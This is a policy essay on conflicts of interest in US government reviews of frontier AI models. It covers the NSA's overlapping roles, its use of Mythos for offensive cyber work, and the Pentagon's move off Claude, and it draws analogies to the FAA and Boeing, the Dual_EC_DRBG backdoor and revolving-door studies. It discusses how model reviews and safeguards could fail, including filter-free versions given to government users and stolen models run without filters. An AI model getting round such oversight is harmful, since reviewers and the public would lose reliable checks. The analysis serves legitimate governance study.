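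The military was still using Claude in operations in Iran in mid-March. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said then that it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to another model, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Engineers had to remove each connection to Claude separately, and any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could be used on a classified system. An expert told Scientific American that software changes at the Pentagon are "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Staff who had learned where Claude tends to go wrong also had to learn a new model's weaknesses.

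Some parts of the military moved faster. By 20 March the Marine Corps had decided not to use Claude in Maven, according to *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton). On 10 September, about two weeks after the six months ran out, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, estimated that 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. He said that Maven had switched months earlier and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

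Both men have an interest in saying that the change went well, since Michael helped lead the break and Palantir sells Maven. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, but several of the reports of difficulty they link to are from March. Nobody has published a comparison of how well the military's systems worked before and after the change. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home was enough to do work that took four hours on government systems. But the official was complaining about GenAI.mil itself rather than the models on it, for example because it could not work inside an email inbox.

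The evidence therefore shows only that a determined buyer, with orders from the top and several other companies willing to supply it, needed at least six months to replace one supplier. That delay matters to reviewers because, if testers found a serious flaw in a model that the military relied on, commanders might have to keep using it for months and would have a reason to hope that the flaw was not serious.

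Michael called it a mistake to have relied on one model, and the Pentagon now buys from several companies. In August it added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil alongside Google's Gemini. The Pentagon now depends less on each company, because it could drop one and move its work to the others. Having several suppliers would not help much if reviewers found a danger common to all their models.

### What happened when the FAA relied on Boeing

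A reviewer can be too lenient even when the company cannot walk away from the review. Boeing had to submit the 737 MAX to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), because it cannot sell a new airliner to US airlines until the FAA has certified the design. The FAA approved the aircraft in 2017. Two of them crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died. In both crashes, faulty data from a single sensor caused a new flight-control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

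The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, and US law allows it to delegate the work. Since 2009, a unit of Boeing employees has examined designs and test results on the FAA's behalf, with authority to approve those that meet the rules. The FAA used to appoint the people who did this work, and they reported to it, but Boeing chose the members of the new unit and had them report to Boeing managers.

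The FAA decided which parts of the Boeing 737 MAX review to do itself, and it did fewer as the project went on. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency had delegated 28 of the plane's 87 certification plans to Boeing early in the process, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. Meanwhile, Boeing made MCAS, an automated flight-control system, more powerful without making sure that the FAA's engineers understood the change.

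In September 2020 the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee published the results of an 18-month investigation, which blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The investigators found several cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass on important safety information. One of these employees had asked colleagues what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data. They did not properly investigate, and he did not take his concerns to the FAA.

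In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. In one case, the specialists wanted the MAX's rudder cables to be better protected if an engine broke apart.

Not everyone blamed delegation. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary had concluded in January 2020 that the FAA followed its procedures and that the system was sound. The committee could be right about the procedures even if delegation was to blame, because an agency can follow every rule and still miss a danger if the rules make it depend on what the company chooses to tell it.

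In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed how it works:

- The FAA must approve each company employee who acts for it, and it assigns its own advisers to stay in contact with them.
- Company supervisors who interfere with these employees face fines.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS.
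- The FAA must review the assumptions behind new critical features, including how pilots will react, before it delegates their approval.

These changes have only partly helped. In February 2024 an expert panel required by the act reported on Boeing's reorganised unit. It found that managers had fewer opportunities to retaliate against employees who acted for the FAA, but could still do so, for example through decisions about pay.

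The FAA can legally refuse to certify an aircraft, and it kept the MAX grounded for 20 months after the second crash. The NSA has no such power over AI models. This difference makes the Boeing case more worrying for AI reviewers, because even with that power, the FAA deferred to a company that knew more than it did. A licensing law would therefore not be enough to make the NSA a tougher reviewer if the agency still relied on developers to explain their models.

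In other respects, AI reviewers are better placed than the FAA was. As far as outsiders know, developers' employees do not sign off on models on the government's behalf. Reviewers can also run a model thousands of times and see what it does, whereas much of the FAA's evidence about MCAS came from Boeing's analysis. Several American companies build frontier models, so the government has more alternatives than the FAA had with Boeing, the only US maker of large airliners.

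## When one agency uses, promotes and evaluates the same models

The NSA wants to use the models it reviews in its own work, whereas the FAA had no use for the 737 MAX itself. The NSA has tried Anthropic's Mythos on its own defences and for finding weaknesses in foreign networks, and the president has ordered security agencies to adopt new models quickly. The NSA therefore has conflicting roles even if no company ever pressures it.

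### The NSA's roles

The NSA now has at least five roles that bear on frontier models, and each could lead it to want something different from a review:

| Role | What the NSA does | What it could want as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Helps build the classified benchmark; its director determines the threshold | A test of the abilities it cares about most |
| Designating models | Its director decides which models meet the threshold | An early look at as many models as possible |
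| Using models | Tries out commercial models and plans to analyse intercepted data with AI | Capable models, soon and without restrictions |
| Defending networks | Protects national security systems and helps AI companies protect their models | Flaws found and repaired |
| Spying on foreign networks and preparing operations against them | Looks for ways in | Flaws left open in software that its targets use |

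A single unit holds some of these roles. The NSA's cybersecurity directorate works on both intelligence collection and cyberdefence, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the overlap between the top two rows. One official both sets the standard and applies it, and nobody outside the process has the technical expertise to catch errors. The order reduces this problem only slightly, because the director must consult other officials but need not follow their advice. The criticism would apply even to an agency that had no use for AI, since a director who set the threshold wrongly would repeat the mistake with every model. The federation wants government-funded research centres to act as outside assessors.

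### What the NSA does with the models

In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at an industry event, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* pointed out that "access" could mean using a model through its developer's service, running a copy on government computers, or testing the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say which models the agency already used, or whether any developer had given it an unreleased one.

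The best-documented case is the NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos. In April Axios reported that the agency was using the preview version, although the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. CISA, which defends civilian agencies, did not have access at the time. The NSA looked for flaws first in its own systems and then in Microsoft's, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. In June the Financial Times reported that the agency was using the model for offensive work and had about half a dozen Anthropic engineers on site (Ferreira, 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*).

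Officials told The New York Times in August, however, that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally, to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. It remains unclear whether the agency has used the model in a live operation.

The president has also told the agency to adopt AI faster. On 5 June, three days after the executive order on reviews, he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with national security roles. Government Executive (2026) linked it to a growing view in the White House that these agencies were adopting frontier AI too slowly. The memorandum requires them to maintain "deep, proactive partnerships with industry" and make the most advanced models widely available to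 their staff "without delay". It gave them 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that staff would no longer have worse models than the public. Small Wars Journal notes that the memorandum drops its predecessor's requirements for several layers of review before deployment.

NSPM-11 requires agencies to test the systems they adopt and make sure they are reliable and controllable, and the NSA's director must submit standard methods for doing so. The NSA must also form partnerships with willing AI companies to protect their models from theft. These partnerships can include joint attack exercises and help with vetting staff. This work could make the NSA a better-informed reviewer. But the same director now has to help speed up the use of frontier models, partner with their developers, and decide which models are dangerous enough to need review.

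### Does using a model bias the reviewer?

The argument that these roles conflict has three premises:

- The agency values the capability it is judging.
- This can affect which models it flags, which weaknesses it tries to get fixed and what it discloses.
- Outsiders cannot see whether it has done so.

The NSA clearly values models that are good at hacking, though one could object that anyone competent to judge such models probably does too. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) argues that the intelligence agencies should obviously help assess models because of their expertise, but should not control the whole process. The NSA also has a strong interest in defence, since hostile states could use the same models against American networks. This does not simply offset its interest in hacking, because different decisions involve different interests.

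It is unclear whether the NSA's interests would lead it to flag more models or fewer. Critics might expect it to go easy on a model it wants to use, and the pressure to adopt models without delay gives it a reason to, because a serious warning could hold up its own purchase. But a developer that joins the voluntary framework gives the government early access to a covered model, so an agency that wants "all the models" has a reason to set the threshold low. It might also prefer a powerful model to stay off the market while it has the model to itself.

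The NSA may also lose little when a developer tightens its safeguards. Developers can give a government user a version without the usual filters, as they have for some testers, so the agency could support strict safeguards for the public while keeping the full capability for itself. It would lose more if the developer removed the model's hacking ability. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can materially modify a system their staff depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects missions from sudden changes, but it could give an agency that likes a model's hacking ability a say in whether the developer may reduce it.

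The best objection to the whole argument is that an agency has good reason to find the flaws in a model it relies on. If Mythos leaked secrets or damaged the systems it was meant to protect, the NSA would be among the first to suffer. Using a model also teaches staff things that a short review would miss. In June Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos got into nearly all of "our classified systems" within hours. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that a US official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was part of an exercise in which the NSA's own testers attacked internal networks to find weaknesses. Either way, the agency learned something important about the model by using it.

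This objection is convincing for flaws that would hurt the NSA. It is weaker for dangers that mostly affect other people, such as a model that helps criminals attack small hospitals, because the agency could use the model safely without addressing them. It fails for flaws that Mythos finds in software used by foreign targets. The NSA has good reason to look for those flaws but may want to keep them secret, which leaves the software's other users exposed.

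Outsiders have little chance of checking the NSA's verdicts. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the GAO no role. She accepts that keeping the benchmark secret stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. Members of the congressional intelligence committees can ask to see classified work, so the NSA faces some scrutiny. But this doesn't help a bank or hospital decide whether to trust a verdict, because it never sees the results of that scrutiny.

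The NSA therefore has an opportunity, and sometimes a motive, to slant its findings, but there is no public evidence that it has done so in reviewing an AI model. Better evidence comes from older cases in which one body combined similar roles and some of its records later became public.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible both for encouraging private companies to build nuclear power stations and for making sure the stations were safe. The commission also ran the nuclear weapons programme and paid for much of the country's reactor research.

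In 1957 the commission published a study by Brookhaven National Laboratory, which estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill up to 3,400 people. Brookhaven revised the study in 1964 and 1965 for the larger reactors that companies were then planning, and found that the worst case could be as high as 45,000 deaths. The commission did not publish the new results, and released the papers only in 1973, when it faced a possible lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials had a respectable reason to hesitate, since nobody could say how likely such an accident was and the number alone might mislead people. But the same was true of the lower estimate they had published in 1957.

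The commission had already tried to manage the conflict internally. In 1961 it separated its regulatory staff from the staff who promoted nuclear power, but the same five commissioners remained in charge of both. The regulators also depended for safety research on the reactor development division, whose higher priority was building a new type of reactor. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, experts from the commission's own laboratories said they doubted its assumptions about whether emergency cooling would work.

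In the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, giving safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to a separate agency. But many of the staff and habits carried over. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the new regulator.

This is fairly strong evidence that a body with a stake in a technology may withhold bad news about it. It also suggests that putting the NSA's reviewers in a separate office would not be enough if they still answered to the same director and relied on the agency staff who use the models for technical help. The comparison is limited because the commission's main promotional duty was to build an industry, whereas the NSA mostly wants tools for its own work. NSPM-11 narrows this difference by making partnership with the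 industry part of the NSA's job.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker cannot guess. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods of generating them. One of these, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA, which also has the job of breaking foreign encryption.

The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve on which it is easy to multiply a point by a number but practically impossible to work out afterwards which number it was. The generator starts with a secret number s. It computes the next secret number, s′, and then an output, where x( ) means the horizontal coordinate of a point:

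s′ = x(sP)

output = x(s′Q), with 16 bits removed

Suppose that whoever chose the points made P a multiple of Q, so that P = dQ, and kept d. They could see an output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and recover the point s′Q. Multiplying it by d gives:

d(s′Q) = s′(dQ) = s′P

The horizontal coordinate of s′P is the generator's next secret number, so they could predict all its later output. Anyone without d would notice nothing wrong.

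Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described this possibility in 2007. They did not claim that anybody knew d, and outsiders had no way to find out. NIST kept the method in its standard. In September 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden accused the NSA of deliberately weakening it. NIST promptly advised people to stop using the method and later removed it. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products, though RSA denied knowingly weakening anything.

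The NSA has never confirmed that it had a back door. Michael Wertheimer, its former research director, wrote in 2015 that the agency should have stopped supporting the method as soon as researchers pointed out that a back door was possible. The leaked documents and the method's design both suggest that there was one, although the later discovery of where the NSA's elliptic-curve seeds came from suggests that suspicion of its mathematics is not always justified.

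NIST asked a panel of outside cryptographers and other experts to review its dealings with the NSA. In their 2014 reports, they concluded that NIST had relied too much on the NSA's expertise, and recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and be able to reject the NSA's advice when necessary. NIST was a civilian body with formal control of the standard, but that control did not help much while NIST could not independently judge what the NSA gave it. NIST's position under Executive Order 14409 is weaker, since it only advises on the benchmark.

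The case also suggests that users don't always want flaws removed. US agencies rely on NIST's standards, so the NSA had a reason to keep them strong. But it may have thought that a weakness only it could exploit was harmless to its own side. If so, it misjudged the risk. In 2015 the network company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, which US government agencies also used. Someone had replaced the point Q in Juniper's version of Dual_EC_DRBG with another, which could have let them read protected traffic.

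### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

When a government agency finds a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, it can tell the maker, who can then fix it for everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into other people's systems. US agencies decide which to do through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. According to OODA Loop, departments such as the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security tend to favour disclosure, while defence and intelligence agencies are more likely to want to keep a flaw secret.

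The U.S. Government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets out how they decide:

1. The agency that found the flaw reports it to a secretariat and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. Those with a stake have five business days to agree or object.
3. If they disagree, their experts have seven business days to look for a compromise.
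4. A board from ten departments and agencies approves the agreed recommendation or votes. An agency with a stake can appeal through the National Security Council.

Once a year, the board has to reconsider each flaw it keeps. The NSA runs the secretariat, which must be "neutral and independent", and also takes part in the board's decisions as part of the Defense Department. But White House staff coordinate the process because, according to the policy, agencies have competing interests and so "it is important that the equity process be led outside any single agency". Executive Order 14409 takes the opposite approach with AI models, since the officials who advise the NSA's director have no vote and no right of appeal.

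There is little public evidence on how well the process works. In 2015 the NSA said that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its review, but it did not say when it disclosed them. A former White House official told reporters it was reasonable to assume that the agency had used many of them to gather intelligence before disclosing them, according to Lincoln Daily News. In 2016 the researcher Jason Healey estimated with only "moderate confidence" that the NSA was holding dozens of flaws rather than the hundreds he had expected, as Fortune (2016) reported.

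The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* later gave official figures. The government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in the 2023 fiscal year, of which 29 were new and 10 were reconsidered cases from earlier years. The reconsidered cases suggest that the yearly review has some effect. But the government keeps secret how many flaws agencies submitted and how many they left out of the process, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Thirty-nine disclosures would be 91% of 43 flaws but only 39% of 100, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government discloses most flaws.

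A flaw that an agency keeps secret can be stolen and used in attacks. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. One of them exploited a flaw in Windows that the agency had reportedly used for more than five years. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, reportedly after the NSA warned it, but two months later the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. The NSA does not keep every flaw secret. In January 2020 it publicly took credit for reporting another serious Windows flaw to Microsoft. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, written after the first Shadow Brokers leaks, defends the government's process for deciding which flaws to disclose but urges the White House and the NSA to be more open.

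It is unclear how far the process covers what reviewers learn from AI models. A trick that bypasses a model's safeguards could count as a weakness in an information system, but the policy excludes some cases where people merely misuse a product's existing features. Nondisclosure agreements with companies, which the executive order allows for, can also limit what the government reveals.

Companies can also report software flaws to Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse. When Trump signed the order, heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* warned that the NSA and others would control the flaws and decide whether anyone fixed them. In practice, the reports go through a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which works with software makers on disclosure. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley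 Rein, says the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department manage Gold Eagle together. This should make it harder for the NSA to withhold a flaw that a company has reported. But Gold Eagle is voluntary for companies, and nothing public indicates that the NSA has to send it the flaws that its own staff find with Mythos.

The number of flaws may be a bigger problem than the rules. The equities board normally meets once a month and disclosed 39 flaws in a year, whereas models like Mythos can find thousands. Gold Eagle may have trouble keeping up too. Security expert Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the institute's team has too few analysts and that, without more money, reports could wait weeks or months. If agencies cannot discuss each flaw, they will need general rules about which ones to disclose automatically. Because the NSA will probably know the most about what the models have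 found, it would also have a large influence over those rules.

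## How familiarity and career moves can shape judgment

Even when an agency has no conflicting duties, its officials may work with the same developers for years and later want jobs with them. This can shift their judgment without a bribe, a threat or an order from above.

### How judgment can shift without corruption

Testers and developers have often studied the same subjects and worked at the same companies, so they tend to agree about which dangers are serious. Kwak's theory of cultural capture predicts that officials will lean toward the views of people they see as part of their own group. A narrow career path could encourage this. An article in ProMarket found only five lawyers in the SEC's enforcement division in 2019 who had worked on shareholders' lawsuits against companies. None of the division's lawyers it identified in 2015 left to do such work. The article suggests that this may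 be cultural capture, though lawyers could also have avoided such work for other reasons, such as pay.

Officials may also accept a company's framing of a problem. Suppose a developer shows reviewers that its filters block nearly all harmful requests. A reviewer might spend 30 days confirming this and never ask what would happen if someone stole the model and ran it without the filters. The review would then miss the main danger, even if everything the developer said was true.

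Working relationships can also affect a tester's judgment. An engineer at the company who has patiently answered a tester's questions for weeks might argue that a "serious" finding is only "moderate". The evidence might support either rating, and the tester may feel pressure to agree because he or she will need the engineer's help again next month. This pressure probably affects borderline findings most, and these are also the hardest for a supervisor to check.

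Finally, an official who hopes to work for a company has a reason not to annoy it, even if nobody has offered a job.

These explanations make different predictions, so researchers can test them separately. If people bring the industry's outlook with them, officials who came from industry should be more lenient in general. If hopes of a job matter more, officials who later leave for industry should be more lenient, especially toward likely employers.

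### Why job hopes could make officials stricter

An official could also impress future employers by being good at the job. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2015) calls this the "human capital" hypothesis. A law firm that defends clients against the SEC wants people who know how the SEC builds a case, and a government lawyer can demonstrate that knowledge by winning difficult cases.

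Lucca, Seru and Trebbi examine a related idea, "regulatory schooling", in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014). Officials may favour complicated rules, or enforce them strictly, because expertise in those rules will raise their pay when they leave. If so, the public may suffer from needless complexity rather than lax enforcement.

### What studies of other officials found

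Makkai and Braithwaite's *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992) identifies three distinct forms of capture among inspectors of Australian nursing homes: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems that homes had in meeting standards, and lacking toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes, while those who hoped for a future industry job were more likely to show the other two forms. But neither attitudes nor careers explained much about how strictly inspectors enforced the rules, so sympathetic officials are not necessarily lenient. Tougher inspectors were also more likely to leave the agency, which could make an agency softer over time even if no inspector's attitudes changed.

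Lucca and colleagues collected about 35,000 online CVs of current and former US banking regulators and compared their job moves with the number of severe enforcement orders in each state and year. If regulators were trading leniency for jobs, fewer should have left for the private sector when enforcement was strict. Instead, slightly more left, and many more people joined the regulators. Lucca and colleagues consider this consistent with regulatory schooling, but call their test "naïve". Banks in trouble need people who understand enforcement orders, so they might hire more former regulators whether or not those regulators had been strict. The study also does not link any official's decisions to the bank that later hired them.

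In the SEC study, deHaan and colleagues did track individual officials, following the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 31% had left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

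SEC lawyers who later joined private firms won higher damages on average, but were no more or less likely to bring about criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The difference was clearer for those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for how often it did this, rather than a typical firm, was associated with 28% higher damages and increases of about 7% in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and of charges against the chief executive. In a smaller set of data, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were neither tougher nor softer than their colleagues.

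These results mostly count against capture, but there were exceptions. On some measures, enforcement was weaker when the lawyers who went on to specialist firms were based in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or joined firms with many former SEC staff. The study also covers only cases the SEC chose to bring, so it would miss a lawyer who dropped an investigation as a favour to a future employer. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objects in *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* that statistics may miss the revolving door's subtler effects. Cox and Thomas (2019) describe the research on SEC enforcement staff as inconclusive in *Revolving Elites*.

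The best evidence for capture comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) analyses just over a million patent applications and the later careers of the examiners who decided them. Many examiners leave for better-paid work at the law firms that file applications. The office assigns applications almost at random within each technical specialism, so examiners cannot pick easy cases from a firm they like.

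Patent examiners granted between 12.6% and 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. For every 100 applications from such a firm, they approved about 8 to 12 more than otherwise expected. The lower figure accounts for how generous each examiner was overall and how often each firm usually succeeded, so it cannot be explained merely by lenient examiners leaving more often or good firms hiring more examiners.

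An examiner might still have had some other reason to favour a particular firm, such as admiring its work. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested this in several ways:

- Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, where they might equally have found work. Grant rates there were 6.2% to 11% higher.
- The favouritism was stronger in years when firms were hiring many examiners.
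- Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near the places where they had studied, which is also where they tended to find jobs. Examiners who stayed at the office did not.

The patents examiners granted to their future employers also received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests these patents were of lower quality. But the results do not show that anyone made a deal, since an unspoken understanding would produce the same pattern. Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that their findings are not enough to justify restricting examiners' later jobs, because restrictions could deter talented people from joining the office, and the prospect of a better job may make examiners work harder.

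The patent and SEC results are compatible. The SEC study measures how tough departing lawyers were on average, so it could miss a lawyer who was tough in general but lenient with a future employer. The patent study is better evidence about that kind of favouritism because it compares how the same examiner treated different firms.

### How far the evidence applies to AI testers

No comparable study of AI testers is available, but their position resembles that of both SEC lawyers and patent examiners:

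| | SEC lawyers | Patent examiners | Government AI testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely private employers | Law firms that defend companies | Law firms that file applications | Often the developers they review |
| Skill that these employers want | Handling SEC cases | Getting patents granted | Finding and fixing weaknesses in models |
| Who can see an official's work | Opposing lawyers and the court | The firm, which receives decisions bearing the examiner's name | Mainly the agency and the developer |
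| Average effect of a later move to industry | Tougher on some measures | More lenient to the future employer | Unknown |

A tester who hopes to join a developer has good reason to find flaws. Developers employ people to attack their own models, and a tester who found something those people had missed would look like a strong candidate. But a developer benefits from hearing about a flaw privately and may suffer if the tester presses for a delay or tells the public. Hopes of a job might therefore make testers more thorough in looking for flaws but more timid about acting on them. Counting the flaws they find would not reveal this timidity.

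Favouritism as large as the patent examiners' would make reviews less reliable, but not worthless. If leniency led the honest evaluator in the earlier invented example to flag 70% of dangerous models instead of 80%, the chance that a cleared model was dangerous would rise from about 5% to about 8% (60 / 780). This estimate is only rough because it uses a figure from patent examination, which is a very different job.

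How often officials move to industry also varies between agencies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) describes a study of 6,430 directors and senior executives at the largest US listed companies, of whom 495 had worked in government. Of those 495, 113 came from the military and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and few or none came from the FAA. The study counts moves into top company jobs and does not measure whether anyone's decisions changed. It is a reason to look closely at senior defence officials, but it reveals little about the engineers who test models.

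### Collin Burns's four days at CAISI

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct CAISI. The White House pushed him out on a Thursday, after he had started that Monday, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said that officials were concerned about his work for Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration, and that some senior White House figures had not been told about his selection beforehand.

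The Commerce Department gave a blander account. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and told The Daily Signal that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The department chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

Burns's tie to Anthropic does not seem to have been a secret. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays the Post's account that the White House acted after realising where he had worked, but this suggests that officials communicated poorly within the government, not that Burns hid it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job. If that is right, Burns had removed the most obvious financial conflict, though he might still have felt loyal to former colleagues or been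 reluctant to criticise work he had helped with.

Recusal, or stepping aside from decisions about a former employer, would have been awkward for a director. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers known to have testing agreements until three more signed in May, so until then Burns would have had to stay out of every review under the known agreements. A deputy could have made the decisions about Anthropic while Burns hired staff and improved the tests, but Burns's choice of tests could still have helped or hurt his former employers.

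Recusal would have removed much of the risk that Burns might favour Anthropic, but it would not have helped if the White House objected to him because he came from a company the administration was fighting.

CAISI lost a director with recent experience inside two leading developers when Burns was removed. Fall had a long career in government and academia, but he stayed only about three months, and an official told The Next Web (*Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*) that his appointment was always meant to be temporary. This may also discourage other researchers, who now know they could sell their shares and move house for the job, then lose it within a week.

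### Recruiting from a small pool

Like Burns, Paul Christiano had worked for a developer before joining the centre. A former OpenAI researcher, he became its head of AI safety in 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. Few people have trained or tested frontier models, and most of them learned to do so at the companies whose models CAISI now evaluates or at small organisations that work with those companies.

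A tester who wants to keep working with frontier models may see all five developers that have agreements with CAISI as possible employers, so almost any review could involve a company the tester would like to join. This makes it harder to keep the hope of a future job out of reviews than at the patent office, where only 29% of applications came from firms that hired any examiners.

Skilled staff may not stay long. Lucca and colleagues found that banking regulators typically stayed six years, but those with advanced degrees left about two years sooner than others. Short stays give officials less time to grow close to a company, but they also mean officials move to their next job sooner and the agency has less in-house experience.

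It is easier for outsiders to find out where a tester used to work than what the tester owns, because the US officials who have to publish their finances are mostly senior ones. Recusal is more practical for ordinary testers than it was for Burns. Someone who came from OpenAI could stay out of reviews of OpenAI's models and still review models from the other four developers. But there would have to be enough colleagues to take over the OpenAI reviews, and the tester would still be judging a former employer's rivals.

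A ban on hiring from developers would exclude many skilled testers. It would also exclude company critics such as Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI engineer who objected to the Pentagon's use of the companies' risk forecasts. Makkai and Braithwaite reject this kind of ban because they found that capture depended more on the situation than on an official's past.

### David Sacks and the 30-day window

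David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had much more influence over the review system than any individual tester. He was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until late March 2026 and continued to influence its AI policy afterwards. According to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), he attended official briefings on the draft order in May and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose voluntary testing. But on the morning of the planned signing, he called Trump to object. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes an official who said that Sacks made the call "unbeknownst to anybody" and derailed the order.

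Sacks reportedly argued that voluntary reviews would become a licensing system in practice, slow the release of American models, and be easy for a later administration to make compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced models, also spoke to Trump before he cancelled the signing. However, *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said Trump cancelled it mainly because he dislikes regulation.

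Sacks then helped shape the version Trump signed on 2 June. A source credited him with securing the 30-day window, the voluntary framework and the limit to advanced models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. He and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, also pushed for the clause against mandatory licensing. This may give him too much credit, because Frazier and Rozenshtein found that the leaked May draft was already voluntary and contained the clause. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* identifies the cut from 90 days to 30 as the notable change between the versions.

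There were reasonable arguments for a shorter window. A company that took part would release its model later than one that did not, and CAISI might not have had the staff to review several models at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. Frazier and Rozenshtein still thought the benefits of a 90-day review outweighed the drawbacks.

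While in office, Sacks was an unpaid "special government employee", a status for temporary advisers that let him keep working in private industry. US law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the White House gave him two waivers in March 2025. The waivers stated that he had sold or was selling most of his crypto and AI assets, and that the rest were "not so substantial" as to influence his work, according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025).

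Axios (2025) reported that a White House memo posted that June showed him selling stakes in companies such as xAI and Meta. In December, Michigan Public (2025) reported that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis. According to an earlier letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, outsiders could not check the claims in his crypto waiver because his financial disclosure form was not public.

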